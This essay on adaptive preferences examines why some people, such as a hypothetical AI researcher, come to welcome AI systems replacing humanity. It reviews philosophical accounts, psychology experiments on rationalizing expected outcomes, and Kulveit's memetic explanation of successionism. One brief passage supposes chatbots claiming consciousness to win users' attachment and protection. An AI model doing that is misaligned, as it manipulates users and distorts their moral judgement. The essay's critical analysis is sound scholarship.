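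Lena might do this with the word "flourishing". She has always said she wants a future full of it. At twenty-five she meant people making friends, raising children and finding things out, but now she means complex information processing on a very large scale. She thinks she has kept her values and noticed that AI systems would realise them better. The researcher who told Sigal Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI systems, because they had learned from human text, may always have used the phrase that way. But if he once meant living people, and started to mean text when he stopped expecting the people to last, he has made the mistake Eftekhari describes.

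The account also applies when people keep the meanings of their reasons but change the weights. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes a driver who cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than about the elegance of its interior because he has a long commute. He then finds that he can't buy the efficient car. This gives him no reason to start caring more about interiors, because his commute is as long as ever. Whether an option is available has no bearing on how much fuel efficiency matters. Lena's forecast likewise gives her no reason to attach more weight to human cruelty than before.

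Eftekhari allows feasibility to count when we decide what to do, since such decisions depend on more than the qualities of the options. A man on a diet may grant that the dessert is better than the fruit in every respect he can think of and still take the fruit because he wants to stick to his plan. An option's infeasibility can likewise be one consideration among others, and there is no general rule about how much it should weigh. Some people keep working for a hopeless cause because giving it up would betray what they care about most, and others can stop without being irrational. So Lena could reasonably give up campaigning for a human-led future, but she was mistaken to think less of that future.

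However, people sometimes seem right to change what they mean by a word because they have lost an option. A man who loses his hearing might at first think that he will never again have a proper conversation, meaning one spoken aloud. He learns to sign, and after a year he counts signing as proper conversation and thinks his old idea of it was too narrow. His hearing loss prompted the change, but the change looks like an improvement. Eftekhari could reply that the man learned something about conversation by signing, and that what he learned justifies the new meaning. That seems right, and it suggests that whether Lena's change of meaning is justified depends heavily on whether she has had a comparable experience. She has not yet met an AI system whose flourishing she could recognise.

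### Is adaptation the problem at all?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks the whole search has been a mistake. He claims that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, something other than their being adaptive must explain why. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

The people who come out of Crisp's cinema wanting ice cream can buy some in the foyer, so they haven't adapted to anything. Yet Colburn finds the same fault in them as in the fox. The fault is therefore covert influence, and adaptation is only one way it can occur. A referee for Bruckner's reply made the converse point that people can adapt to their options without covert influence, and concluded that Colburn and Bruckner were no longer contributing to the debate about adaptive preferences. Bruckner thought they might still be explaining what was wrong with some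 adaptive preferences.

Suppose Lena has a colleague, Tomas, who has welcomed AI succession since he read science fiction at the age of twelve. He never wanted a human-led future, so he never had to give one up. Like Lena, he says without good evidence that AI systems will be free of cruelty. If that lack of evidence is the flaw in her view, his view has the same flaw. On Dorsey's approach, we should criticise both of them for it, and Lena's disappointment is irrelevant to the criticism.

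Eftekhari's paper, partly a reply to Dorsey, claims to identify an error specific to adaptation, which is letting the loss of an option change considerations unrelated to that loss. But the driver with the long commute could make much the same error without losing any option. He might start to care more about interiors because a neighbour he envies has a beautiful one. Dorsey could say that the real fault is letting something irrelevant change one's standards, and that losing an option is only one way this can happen.

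I think Dorsey is probably right about what explains the fault, but less follows from this than the title of his paper suggests. The fault in a drunk driver's driving is that he swerves and brakes late, and a sober man who does the same drives just as badly. But the police still have good reason to check for drink. Similarly, if disappointment often leads people to change their standards for no good reason, it is worth knowing that Lena was disappointed, even though her disappointment isn't itself the mistake.

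Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who were mostly concerned with poverty and the position of women, offer one well-known answer. They noticed that people who have had very little for a long time often say they are satisfied. A woman who never went to school may say she doesn't want an education. Sen and Nussbaum's main concern is that she lacks something of real value, whether she adapted to her circumstances, believed her parents or worked out her view for herself. They would ask what people are actually able to do and be. If a good human life needs self-government, then Lena and Tomas are both wrong to be content with losing it.

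The danger is that a philosopher who is wrong about what is valuable may dismiss the preferences of someone who is right. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (Begon 2018) discusses disabled people who deny that their disability is a disadvantage. Many outsiders assume they have adapted to a misfortune. Begon thinks widespread mistrust of people who already get too little say is a serious injustice. But she also thinks people do adapt to deprivation, and that taking their word for everything would leave real injustices in place. Sen and Nussbaum have to decide whether someone has adapted to deprivation or is being unfairly mistrusted, and they can't always do that from a view about which goods matter.

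### From one life to everyone's

Nearly all of this literature is about choices in people's own lives, such as what the fox should eat, whether the wife should wash the dishes and which car the driver should buy. Lena is also making a claim about what would be good for some eight billion other people, anyone who might come after them and perhaps the AI systems themselves. A preference that is a perfectly good guide to her own life can be useless for judging what would be good for all of them.

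Begon distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. She thinks that none of them are autonomous, but that only the first kind are irrational. So we can decline to base a policy on what someone wants without calling her irrational. Whether AI succession would be good is a third question, because a person might be right about her own interests and about what is fair to those now living, and still be wrong about the value of the long-run future.

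Colburn's original account has to be modified at this step. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015), a later paper, says that the preferences without covert explanations are exactly those whose satisfaction makes our own lives go well. If that is right and Lena's preference has a covert explanation, getting the AI succession she now wants won't make her any better off. But that doesn't tell us whether AI succession would be good for anyone else. The observation that her stated reasons are not what moves her still holds, and it bears on how far we should trust her judgement as evidence.

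Bruckner's test fares worse. There is some reason to let people pursue whatever they would endorse on reflection when they are the ones who will live with the result. But a person can reflect carefully and still be badly mistaken about other people's good, as many thoughtful defenders of slavery were. Passing the test therefore shows only that Lena is willing to stand by her view. The test is still useful, because she can hardly ask us to adopt a view she would disown after reading the diary.

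On some theories of welfare, Lena's adaptation makes AI succession slightly better, because succession would now please one more person among eight billion. If everybody adapted as she has, the effect would be large, at least if the succession left humans alive to enjoy it.

Costella (2020), in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, argues that philosophers have confused whether adaptive preferences are rational with whether they contribute to well-being. She doubts that autonomy is a good test of rationality, and instead calls an adaptation irrational if it leads someone to strictly prefer the opportunities in her final, restricted set of options to those in her original set. Suppose a man who can no longer become a doctor has come to prefer being a nurse. He would lose nothing if medical school were reopened to him, since he could still be a nurse. If he would rather it stayed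 closed, then as well as changing his view of the jobs, he has changed his view of his opportunities, and Costella considers this second change irrational.

If Lena would be sorry to hear that humans might be able to keep control after all, Costella's test seems to count against her. But unlike the nurse, who can turn down medical school by himself, Lena wouldn't be the one choosing between the two futures. Governments and companies would, and if she honestly thinks AI succession is better, she has a sensible reason to fear that they will choose something else. So the test works much less well when a person can't choose between the options alone.

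Bovens's idea, by contrast, is stronger when applied to claims about which outcomes are good. Preferences about our own lives don't always have to generalise. A mother prefers her own son to other boys, and she wouldn't be incoherent if she didn't also love another boy exactly like him. But someone who claims that an outcome would be good owes us an account of what makes it good, and that account has to apply wherever the same features appear. Lena can't say that our cruelty makes it good for machines to replace us and then refuse to apply that reasoning to equally cruel aliens. She may be attached to the systems she has helped to build, as the mother is to her son, but her attachment gives the rest of us no reason to make way for them. Even if she applies her reasoning consistently, that doesn't prove she is right, for the reason Zimmerman gave.

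Eftekhari's account also gets stricter when the question is which of two futures would be better. In practical matters, Eftekhari allowed infeasibility to count for something, because there is often no point in pursuing what we can't have. That makes sense when we are deciding what to do, but not when we are comparing futures, since a future doesn't become worse by becoming impossible. Bovens is fairly relaxed about people who look at their circumstances in a new light in order to bear them. In Big Think's *A Philosophical Guide to Coping with Life, Death, and Sour Grapes*, he describes how Marcus Aurelius, who spent years in barracks when he would rather have been in Rome, told himself to love the people fate had thrown him together with. This seems admirable, but it would have been a different matter if he had claimed that everyone would be better off living in barracks.

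Dorsey's view needs the least change to cover AI succession. If a preference's history never makes it faulty, it doesn't matter much whether the preference concerns a career or the fate of the species. We should ask whether what Lena and Tomas say about AI succession is true. Sen and Nussbaum would also have us judge the futures themselves, by asking what those living in each could do and be. Nussbaum drew up a fixed list of the abilities that matter most, which Sen declined to do. She wrote it for human beings, and it includes bodily health, friendship and play. Successionists and their critics disagree about whether an AI system could have any of these, or something else worth as much, and we can't settle that by reading Lena's diary.

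## Experiments on whether likely outcomes come to seem better

The philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Lena's change of mind, but they all assume that people change their minds in this way. Elster's fables and historical examples make the process easy to imagine, but they can't show that a forecast alone can cause it. Psychologists have tested this more directly by telling some people that an outcome is likely and others that it is unlikely, then asking everyone how good it would be. The experiments below were about elections, university fees, speed limits, and bans on smoking and plastic bottles, and none concerned AI.

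### From dissonance to forecasts

Festinger thought that people reduce cognitive dissonance by changing whichever of the conflicting thoughts is easiest to change. In 1959 he and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task was enjoyable. Students who received one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who received twenty did. On Festinger's account, one dollar, unlike twenty, was too little to justify lying, so the students who received it came to believe what they had said. In another kind of dissonance experiment, people choose between two things they like about equally, and afterwards rate the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower.

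In both kinds of experiment, people have done something they might want to justify. Lena may want to justify her job, but she did nothing to bring about the outcome she forecasts. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, noted that dissonance researchers had mostly studied outcomes for which people were personally responsible, and only after the outcomes had occurred. They used system justification theory to cover events that people merely expect. The theory holds that people are motivated to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage.

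Someone whose wishes conflict with the world can adjust those wishes or try to change the world. According to *The System Justification Conundrum*, system justification theory predicts that people will adjust their attitudes when they feel that the system is stable and unchangeable. So believing that AI succession is inevitable might change someone's attitude more than believing that it would be powerful or profitable.

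The psychologists William and Claire McGuire stated the idea in its most general form in 1991. Their "rationalization postulate" is that people cope with future events by adjusting how desirable they think an event is to match how likely they think it is. They should therefore think better of an event when it seems more likely and worse of it when it seems less likely. This should happen whether or not they wanted the event to begin with, so the postulate covers both sour grapes and sweet lemons.

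In 1992, Elster and the economist George Loewenstein proposed a different theory, that people savour likely good things and dread likely bad ones. On that view, Lena should have hated the thought of AI succession more as it came to seem more certain. This theory and the postulate both predict that a wanted outcome will look better as it becomes more likely. They disagree only about unwanted outcomes, so evidence about those (lemons) distinguishes the two theories better than evidence about wanted ones (grapes).

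### Why a correlation is not enough

People tend to rate likely things as desirable. Kay and colleagues list several studies that measured this with a correlation, which is 0 when two ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In 1960, William McGuire compared how true and how desirable people thought 48 propositions were, and found an average correlation of .40. A 1975 study of 39 possible future events found .54. In the 1980 American election, expecting Reagan or Carter to win correlated at .51 with preferring that candidate.

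These figures fit the postulate, but they fit wishful thinking equally well. Reagan's supporters may have liked him more because they expected him to win, or expected him to win because they liked him. Living in a town full of Reagan voters could also have produced both attitudes. Data from experts can be just as ambiguous. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a study of expert forecasts, reports that desirability correlated at .33 with the scenarios' current probability and at .43 with their future probability. It treats this as a sign of the experts' optimism, but the same correlations would appear if the experts had come to like whatever they expected. A survey showing that the AI researchers who most expect AI succession also like it most would have this problem too.

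Researchers can test whether likely outcomes come to seem better by changing people's estimate of an event's likelihood and seeing whether their judgement of its desirability follows. McGuire tried this in 1960 and found that it did, though he did not test wanted and unwanted events separately. When he and Claire McGuire did so in 1991, by asking people to list the good and bad consequences of various events, they found no rationalization. In 1982, Tom Pyszczynski found that people who thought they had a good chance of winning a lottery rated the prize as more attractive than people who thought their chances were poor, but only if the prize was large.

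Kay and colleagues thought that Pyszczynski's result explained the McGuires' failure. One event the McGuires had used was a substantial rise in ticket prices for major sports events, and perhaps their students didn't care enough about this to need consoling.

### Bush, Gore and tuition fees

In the week before the presidential election of November 2000, Kay and colleagues gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. The survey opened with a prediction from a group of experts who had supposedly called the last four elections to within one per cent. The researchers had made up five versions, in which Al Gore would win by 51% to 43% or by 49% to 45%, the two candidates would tie at 47%, or George W. Bush would win by one of the same two margins. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for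 them. Of those who gave their politics, 115 were Democrats, 83 were Republicans and 88 were independent or undecided.

In the second experiment, 203 Stanford students rated a possible change in their tuition fees on a scale from 1 to 15. They read that the university's trustees put the chance of the change at 20%, 50% or 80%, based on national trends and Stanford's economic situation. For some students the change was an increase and for others a decrease, and it was either very large or very small.

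Kay and colleagues tested whether desirability rose steadily with likelihood in each group. They reported no effect sizes, but readers can calculate a correlation from each test with the formula r = √(F / (F + df)), where F is the test statistic and df is the second of the two numbers in brackets after it. Psychologists often treat a correlation of .1 as small, .3 as medium and .5 as large.

| Who rated what | Printed result | Correlation |
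|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Bush winning | F(1, 78) = 16.37 | .42 |
| Republicans, Gore winning | F(1, 78) = 16.82 | .42 |
| Democrats, Gore winning | F(1, 110) = 6.00 | .23 |
| Democrats, Bush winning | F(1, 110) = 16.83, p = .07 | .36 or .17 |
| Nonpartisans, Bush winning | F(1, 83) = 1.48 | .13 |
| Nonpartisans, Gore winning | F(1, 83) = 0.95 | .11 |
| Students, large fee decrease | F(1, 43) = 37.75 | .68 |
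| Students, large fee increase | F(1, 53) = 16.24 | .48 |
| Students, small fee decrease | F(1, 39) = 0.25 | .08 |
| Students, small fee increase | F(1, 56) = 0.18 | .06 |

The pattern is roughly what the postulate predicts if people have to care about the outcome. Republicans thought better of Gore, whom most of them presumably didn't want, when they read that he was going to win. Students disliked a large fee increase less when it was likely. The nonpartisans and the students who read about small changes showed no clear trend. (F has no sign, so we can't tell from it which way their slight trends ran.)

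However, the F and p printed for Democrats rating Bush can't both be right. The paper gives F as 16.83 and p as .07, where p is the probability of a trend at least that strong if the forecasts had made no difference. An F of 16.83 would make p much smaller than .001, and a p of .07 would need an F of about 3.4. I suspect the F is wrong, because the paper describes this result as marginal and 16.83 nearly matches the F for Republicans rating Gore. If so, the correlation was only about .17, close to the .13 for nonpartisans, which Kay and colleagues count as no effect. The election study would then provide good evidence of sweet lemons among Republicans but not much among Democrats.

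The fee study has a similar slip. The paper reports that students disliked large increases more than small ones, with p below .001, but its printed F of 1.36 would make p about .25. The .68 for large decreases also looks too high. On the same page, a test of whether likelihood mattered more for large decreases than for small ones only just reached significance, with an F of 3.04. A steep trend for large decreases and a flat one for small decreases should have produced an F at least twice as big, unless the ratings of small decreases were much more scattered. The effects may still be real, but these problems are a reason not to rely on their exact size.

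The forecasts also influenced students' expectations less than it might seem. Kay and colleagues checked them on a separate group of 183 students, who rated how likely the fee change was on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 4.26 for a stated chance of 20%, 4.63 for 50% and 6.00 for 80%. So the students hardly distinguished 20% from 50%, and most of the "steady rise" in perceived likelihood came between 50% and 80%. They also thought fee increases were much more likely (6.24) than decreases (3.64), whatever the trustees said.

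Even so, the forecast only made a large fee increase seem less bad. On average, students in the main experiment always rated decreases as more desirable than increases. Elster's condition for autonomous preferences is that a strict preference must not reverse when the options change, and these averages did not reverse. Explaining why someone would go from dreading AI succession to preferring it would require a much bigger shift.

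The forecast may also have given students a reason to mind the increase less. If the trustees think a large increase is 80% likely in view of Stanford's finances, perhaps Stanford needs the money. People could likewise infer from the election forecasts that the likely winner was popular. Kay and colleagues reply that if people were following the crowd, nonpartisans should have done so too, and nonpartisans' views didn't clearly shift. That is a fair point about the election, but it doesn't address what students could infer about Stanford's finances.

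### When people resist instead

People often want something more after being told they can't have it. Psychologists call this reactance, and it is close to what Elster calls a counteradaptive preference. In a well-known 1966 experiment, people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) concluded in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it still might not happen.

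In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was only probable liked them less. These differences came entirely from students who drove often. Among them, the effects of certainty and probability were almost equal in size (standardised coefficients of .41 and −.40).

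In the election study, Republicans rated Bush higher the more likely he was to win. But every group in that study saw a forecast, so it couldn't show whether they liked him less after bad news, which would be sour grapes, or more after good news, which would not. In this experiment, the students who read nothing more provide a baseline, and ratings moved both above and below it.

In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some of them then read about a ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely. The information concerned the United States for half of the participants and India for the other half. When the ban was certain, participants who read about the United States said that using a phone while driving was less important to them than participants who read about India did. When the ban was only very likely or somewhat likely, participants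 who read about the United States rated phone use as more important than the India group did.

The Indian version was meant to rule out the explanation that people had learned from the ban that banning phones is sensible. If a ban that is certain to happen suggests this, it should do so whether the ban is in India or America. I don't find this completely convincing, since an American might reasonably think that American lawmakers know more about American roads. But it is a better control than anything in the fee study.

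Some of the evidence from the second experiment is weaker than it appears. A comparison of two groups has one degree of freedom (roughly, one independent difference), but the paper uses three, which makes the p values too small. If its F values are correct, the p value should be about .06, not .02, for the certain American ban compared with no ban, and about .10, not .04, for the very likely ban. The comparison between the two countries when a ban was certain remains strong.

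The two papers are hard to reconcile, though Kay is an author of both. In the fee study, an 80% chance of a large increase was enough to make students mind it less. In the driving studies, people resisted restrictions that were very likely and stopped resisting only when the restrictions were certain. The difference may be that officials had yet to vote on the driving laws, so people could still try to stop them, whereas the Stanford students were given only a percentage.

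Suppose Lena thinks AI succession is 90% likely and that the remaining 10% depends on what people do. If the fee study applies to her, she should already have warmed to succession. If the driving studies apply, she should value human control more than ever, and start to adapt only when she stops believing that people can prevent it. In the second case, we would expect sour grapes mainly among people who call AI succession inevitable, and defiance among people who call it very likely.

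Laurin and colleagues also suggest that people may be unable to rationalize some restrictions, even certain ones, because they are too sudden or abhorrent. Their example is a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on. Someone who regards AI succession as the death of everyone she loves might well find it too abhorrent to rationalize. But it hasn't been sudden for people who work in AI, who have had years to get used to the idea.

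### Countries one can't leave and laws that have arrived

People can also feel stuck because they believe that leaving would be hard. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, a 2010 paper by Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay, reports three experiments on the effects of this belief. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one of them. Twenty-eight Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become either harder or easier in the next few years, and then read that Canadian men's starting salaries were 20% higher than women's. The women who expected leaving to become harder were less inclined to blame the gap on a systemic problem with their country. Another experiment found a similar effect with students and their university.

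This is closer to Lena's position in one respect, because she can leave her company but can't go anywhere that AI succession wouldn't reach. The women were also defending pay in Canada, which has nothing to do with emigration policy. If the effect is real, people who feel trapped with AI might start to excuse things about it that are unrelated to why they feel trapped.

With only about 14 women in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the result. Laurin's earlier experiments on the same idea were only a little larger. In one, from the master's thesis *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (Laurin, 2008), 35 Canadians read that leaving would become harder or easier. Those who read that it would become harder gave less support to programmes for disadvantaged people, averaging 5.35 on a seven-point scale against 6.00. Another experiment,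 with 43 people, varied whether the number of women running Canadian companies was about to change. The printed averages show more support for such programmes when the number was going to stay the same, but Laurin predicted and reported the opposite. Most likely someone swapped the labels.

Laurin later studied real events outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) examined whether people's attitudes to events they already knew were coming changed when those events happened. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 people in San Francisco just before the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles and 50 people the week after. The later group viewed the ban more favorably. But the two groups were made up of different people and both were small, so it is hard to know whether anybody had changed their mind.

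The second study followed smokers in Ontario, where the government was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They all estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places, then 127 answered again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the smokers who answered after the ban gave lower estimates than they had the first time, while the others didn't change theirs. Laurin thinks they had adjusted their memories so that the law would bother them less. The measure is clever because people trying to look law-abiding had already described their habits once. But two days of not smoking on patios might have made anyone underestimate how often they used to do it.

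The third study is the most informative. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after his inauguration. She registered the design and analysis in advance, which prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people became more positive about Trump as became more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate, people who thought he performed badly at the inauguration, and people who said they had learned nothing new about him. Their views seemed to shift because the presidency had come to feel more real.

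Even so, more than a third of those whose attitudes toward Trump changed became more negative. The study also had no comparison group of Americans for whom he had not become president. People may view any new president more favorably for a few days because of the ceremony and news coverage.

In the middle of January almost everyone knew that Trump would take office within days, so the shift can't have come from a change in how likely that seemed. If Laurin is right that people adapt mainly when something becomes part of their present, most of the adapting to AI succession would happen after it had occurred, assuming people survived it. But Lena adapted in advance. She may be unusual, or working every day on the systems she expects to take over may have already made that future feel present to her.

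### How well the evidence has held up

Psychologists have had serious trouble repeating some of the classic experiments on dissonance. One type of these experiments asks people to choose between two things they like about equally. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings of the two can move apart even if nobody's attitude changes.

Suppose a woman's true liking for one print is 7 and for another is 6, but on the day of the experiment she happens to rate both at 6.5. Because the ratings are equal, the experimenter offers her a choice between the prints, and she takes the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings are likely to be closer to 7 and 6, so the chosen print seems to have gone up and the rejected one down, even though her liking for each has not changed. Her choice only revealed which one she preferred. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on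 Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a study of cultural differences, notes that researchers have raised many concerns about this procedure and therefore uses a different one.

This artefact can't explain the results about elections and fees. It arises because people sort themselves by what they choose, but participants in those studies made no choices, and the researchers decided which forecast each person read.

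Induced compliance is a different procedure, and the one-dollar experiment is the classic example. In a common modern version, people write an essay arguing against their own view, and only some of them feel free to refuse. According to dissonance theory, those who felt free should change their views more, because they can't tell themselves they had no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), by David Vaidis and colleagues, tested this across many laboratories. People who had felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than people who had not. But people who argued against their own view changed their attitudes more than those who wrote about something neutral.

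Sleegers (2024), replying for the replicators in *When Replication Fails*, agrees that the replication did not disprove dissonance theory, since it was meant to test only one way of demonstrating it. The result leaves room for the simpler explanation that people who write down arguments for a view find some of them persuasive. If that is right, an AI researcher who has to give talks on why succession might be good could come to believe her own arguments whether or not she felt any discomfort.

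This weakens Kay and colleagues' explanation, though not their results, which never depended on choice. They argued that people rationalize what they expect, based on dissonance research showing that people rationalize what they do, and that support is now less secure. Explanations of successionism as a way to relieve discomfort have the same problem.

No independent team seems to have published an attempt to repeat the election or fee experiment exactly. The later studies on speed limits, emigration and Trump are related, but they used different methods, and Kay or Laurin worked on all of them. A replication with a few thousand participants, run by a team with no stake in the theory, would help show whether the findings hold.

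Mitchell and Tetlock (2009), in *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations*, argue that political psychologists are too quick to treat people's reasons as cover for hidden motives, especially when they dislike those people. They add that what look like differences in values are often different beliefs about the facts. To have everyone judge the same facts, they describe imaginary societies in detail. None of the forecasting studies did this. When Republicans rated Gore higher, they might have changed what they wanted from a president or what they expected Gore to do, and the 1-to-9 ratings don't distinguish between these.

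The experiments may instead underestimate how much people rationalize over several years. Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a page from Laurin's research group, says that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it, which fits Bovens's remark about coping strategies. People asked to rate an outcome a minute after getting a forecast may easily notice that they are rationalizing.

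### From fees to human replacement

I think forecasts probably sometimes make people think better of what they expect, at least when they care about the outcome and believe they can't avoid it. But the experiments measured small and fairly quick shifts in attitudes to ordinary political events. A president leaves office after a few years, and a city can repeal a ban. Nobody in these studies faced anything permanent, or anything most people would regard as a catastrophe.

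The questions also differed from the one Lena answered. Kay and colleagues asked how desirable an outcome would be "for you", and the driving studies measured how much a restriction would annoy or bother people. A student can mind a fee increase less without thinking it right for the university to charge more. Lena says AI succession would be good for the universe, including everyone who would lose from it. The studies of Canadian inequality come closest to this kind of judgement because their questions were about a whole society, but they are also among the smallest.

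An experiment closer to her case would tell some people that AI succession was unavoidable and others that it was not, give both groups the same description of the AI systems, and ask whether it would be right for those systems to take humanity's place. Participants would need to care about the answer, and some would need to work in AI. The driving studies suggest adding a third group, told that succession was very likely but that people could still prevent it.

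## Does discomfort explain why people endorse AI succession?

None of those experiments asked about AI, but some writers think the same process is already changing what people want from it. The fullest account is *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that people will adopt ideas that ease the pain whether or not they are true. He believes successionism is one of these ideas. He also believes it is false and dangerous, but he leaves those arguments to an appendix because his subject is why the view might spread.

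### Five kinds of discomfort

Memetics treats ideas roughly as biologists treat genes. People copy ideas from each other, alter them, and pass some on more than others. An idea can spread because it is useful, or because it includes an instruction to convert other people. Kulveit is interested in ideas that spread because they relieve a tension.

Kulveit bases his account of tension on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A person's models of the world can also conflict with each other, which he identifies with cognitive dissonance. When many people have the same conflict, an idea that resolves it has an advantage over ideas that don't. Nobody has to design that idea, because people recombine old ideas and repeat the ones they remember. Lena, for example, could have heard a reason for welcoming AI succession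 from a colleague, rather than thinking of it herself, and remembered it when she forgot the rest of the conversation.

One reader of the essay objected that the conflict seems to be between a prediction and a desire, since people want to be on the right side of history. That is closer to Elster's account, in which Lena's problem was that she wanted something she thought she couldn't have. Most of Kulveit's argument holds under either description.

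He lists five sources of tension. Most people who build AI know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. People grieve in advance over becoming obsolete, because their skills and achievements will seem to matter less once machines do everything better. Extinction is dreadful to think about. People like to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable. And people have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with warnings about AI.

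In a story that eased all of this, Lena's work would make her a hero, history would be on her side and the future would be good. Kulveit thinks the ideas for such a story already circulate. Some are sour grapes, such as the claim that humans are cruel, irrational apes who have wrecked the environment, which makes losing a human-led future seem less bad and perhaps even fair. Others are sweet lemons, which make succession seem more appealing. For example, people compare a preference for humans over digital minds to racism, or call AI systems our children, as Moravec did and Sutton does. Still other ideas are that AI succession is the next stage of history, or that the strong replacing the weak is something to celebrate.

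Kulveit adds that the difficulty of moral philosophy makes this easier, because most people can't tell a sophisticated argument from sophisticated nonsense. He quotes the pseudonymous writer Beff Jezos, who starts from a thermodynamic theory about how matter captures energy and ends by advising people to help the process along. Even if physics makes some futures more likely, it doesn't follow that we should prefer them.

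Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest when artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) seems near, and among people socially close to those building it. If he is right, successionism should be most popular at Lena's company.

Kulveit also describes a way for the view to spread without any discomfort. Users may give more attention and protection to chatbots that claim to be conscious and form bonds with them, which would help spread the idea that AI systems deserve moral concern. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they want their products to seem harmless. He says the overall effect is unclear.

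He doesn't claim that discomfort must lead to successionism, which he calls one of the less common results. Lena could also tell herself that it is better if responsible people develop AGI first, that she can only make AI safer from the inside, or that the risk is small. Another reader compared the problem to death, which people accept, avoid thinking about, or come to describe as natural and meaningful. The reader expected plain acceptance to be the most common response to AI too.

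Successionism is harder to explain by discomfort alone because believing that the risk is small would comfort Lena just as well, and she could say it to her parents. If discomfort drives people to successionism, we should find the view mainly among those who can't believe easier reassurances, perhaps because they know too much about the systems to think the risk is small.

### Builders and bystanders

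Lena's sister Marta teaches chemistry and reads a lot about AI. Both sisters expect AI succession. Marta may grieve over it or dread it, but she has nothing to justify. Lena helps build the systems, so she also has to live with her own part in it.

Believing that AI succession is inevitable troubles Marta because it means losing a future she wanted. If she adapts, she will do so by changing what she wants, as in Elster's account of sour grapes. The same belief can relieve her sister Lena, because if somebody else would build the systems anyway, her own work makes little difference and she has less to feel guilty about. She therefore has a motive to believe that nobody can stop AI. If she believes it for that reason, she has changed her forecast to ease her guilt. Elster would call this wishful thinking, even though she may dread the outcome she predicts.

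The two processes can follow one another in the same person. Lena might take the job for the salary, then come to believe that succession is inevitable because that belief excuses her. Like Marta, she would then have lost the future she wanted, and she could come to value it less because she no longer expects it. Elster's account starts with the forecast, so it would not explain how she came to believe it.

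The psychological evidence also differs between the two cases, though neither kind is strong. Experiments on how people justify their own actions are relevant to Lena, while the studies of elections, fees and driving laws are relevant to Marta because they concern people who only expected something to happen.

One reader complained that Kulveit hadn't said whom his explanation covers, since only people who work in AI and accept that it is dangerous need to see themselves as heroes. Someone replied that the need to see oneself as a hero is only one of the five tensions. That is true, but it leaves the explanation much less specific for bystanders, who have no actions to excuse and are free to stop reading about AI. Another reader, who called himself a "Unionist" (someone who favours union between humans and AI), pointed out that he did not work in the field and so lacked the temptations Kulveit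 described. He argued that humans will eventually find a way to destroy themselves, with or without AI, and that powerful AI offers the best chance that some intelligence survives. He may have been dreading extinction when he reached this view, but his argument doesn't depend on that dread.

People who build AI also have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. Someone who praises AI succession because his company's value depends on enthusiasm for AI may feel no discomfort. Observers could easily mistake this self-interest for an attempt to relieve dissonance, because either motive would lead people who profit from AI to speak well of it.

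### Objections to the explanation

Several readers thought Kulveit had underrated the role of reasoning. One argued that most successionists hold their view largely because of what they think about value, consciousness and the long-run future. He warned that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring, without considering that people may have reached them by a reliable process, would undermine nearly everything anyone believes.

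Kulveit replied that he doesn't explain most ideas this way. People learn to stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. But successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or coordinate with others, and he thinks its ingredients are too unattractive on their own to account for its spread. He also doubts that the arguments persuade people on their merits. He says ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and will tend to choose those that fit what they already believe. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses.

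The last point is based on an impression rather than a count, and few philosophers may have considered the question at all. A more serious problem is that Kulveit set out to explain why the view spread without asking whether it was true, but his reply depends on the arguments for it being bad. If they were good, there would be much less left for discomfort to explain. And if ethics is so hard that clever people can justify anything, that applies to the view's opponents too.

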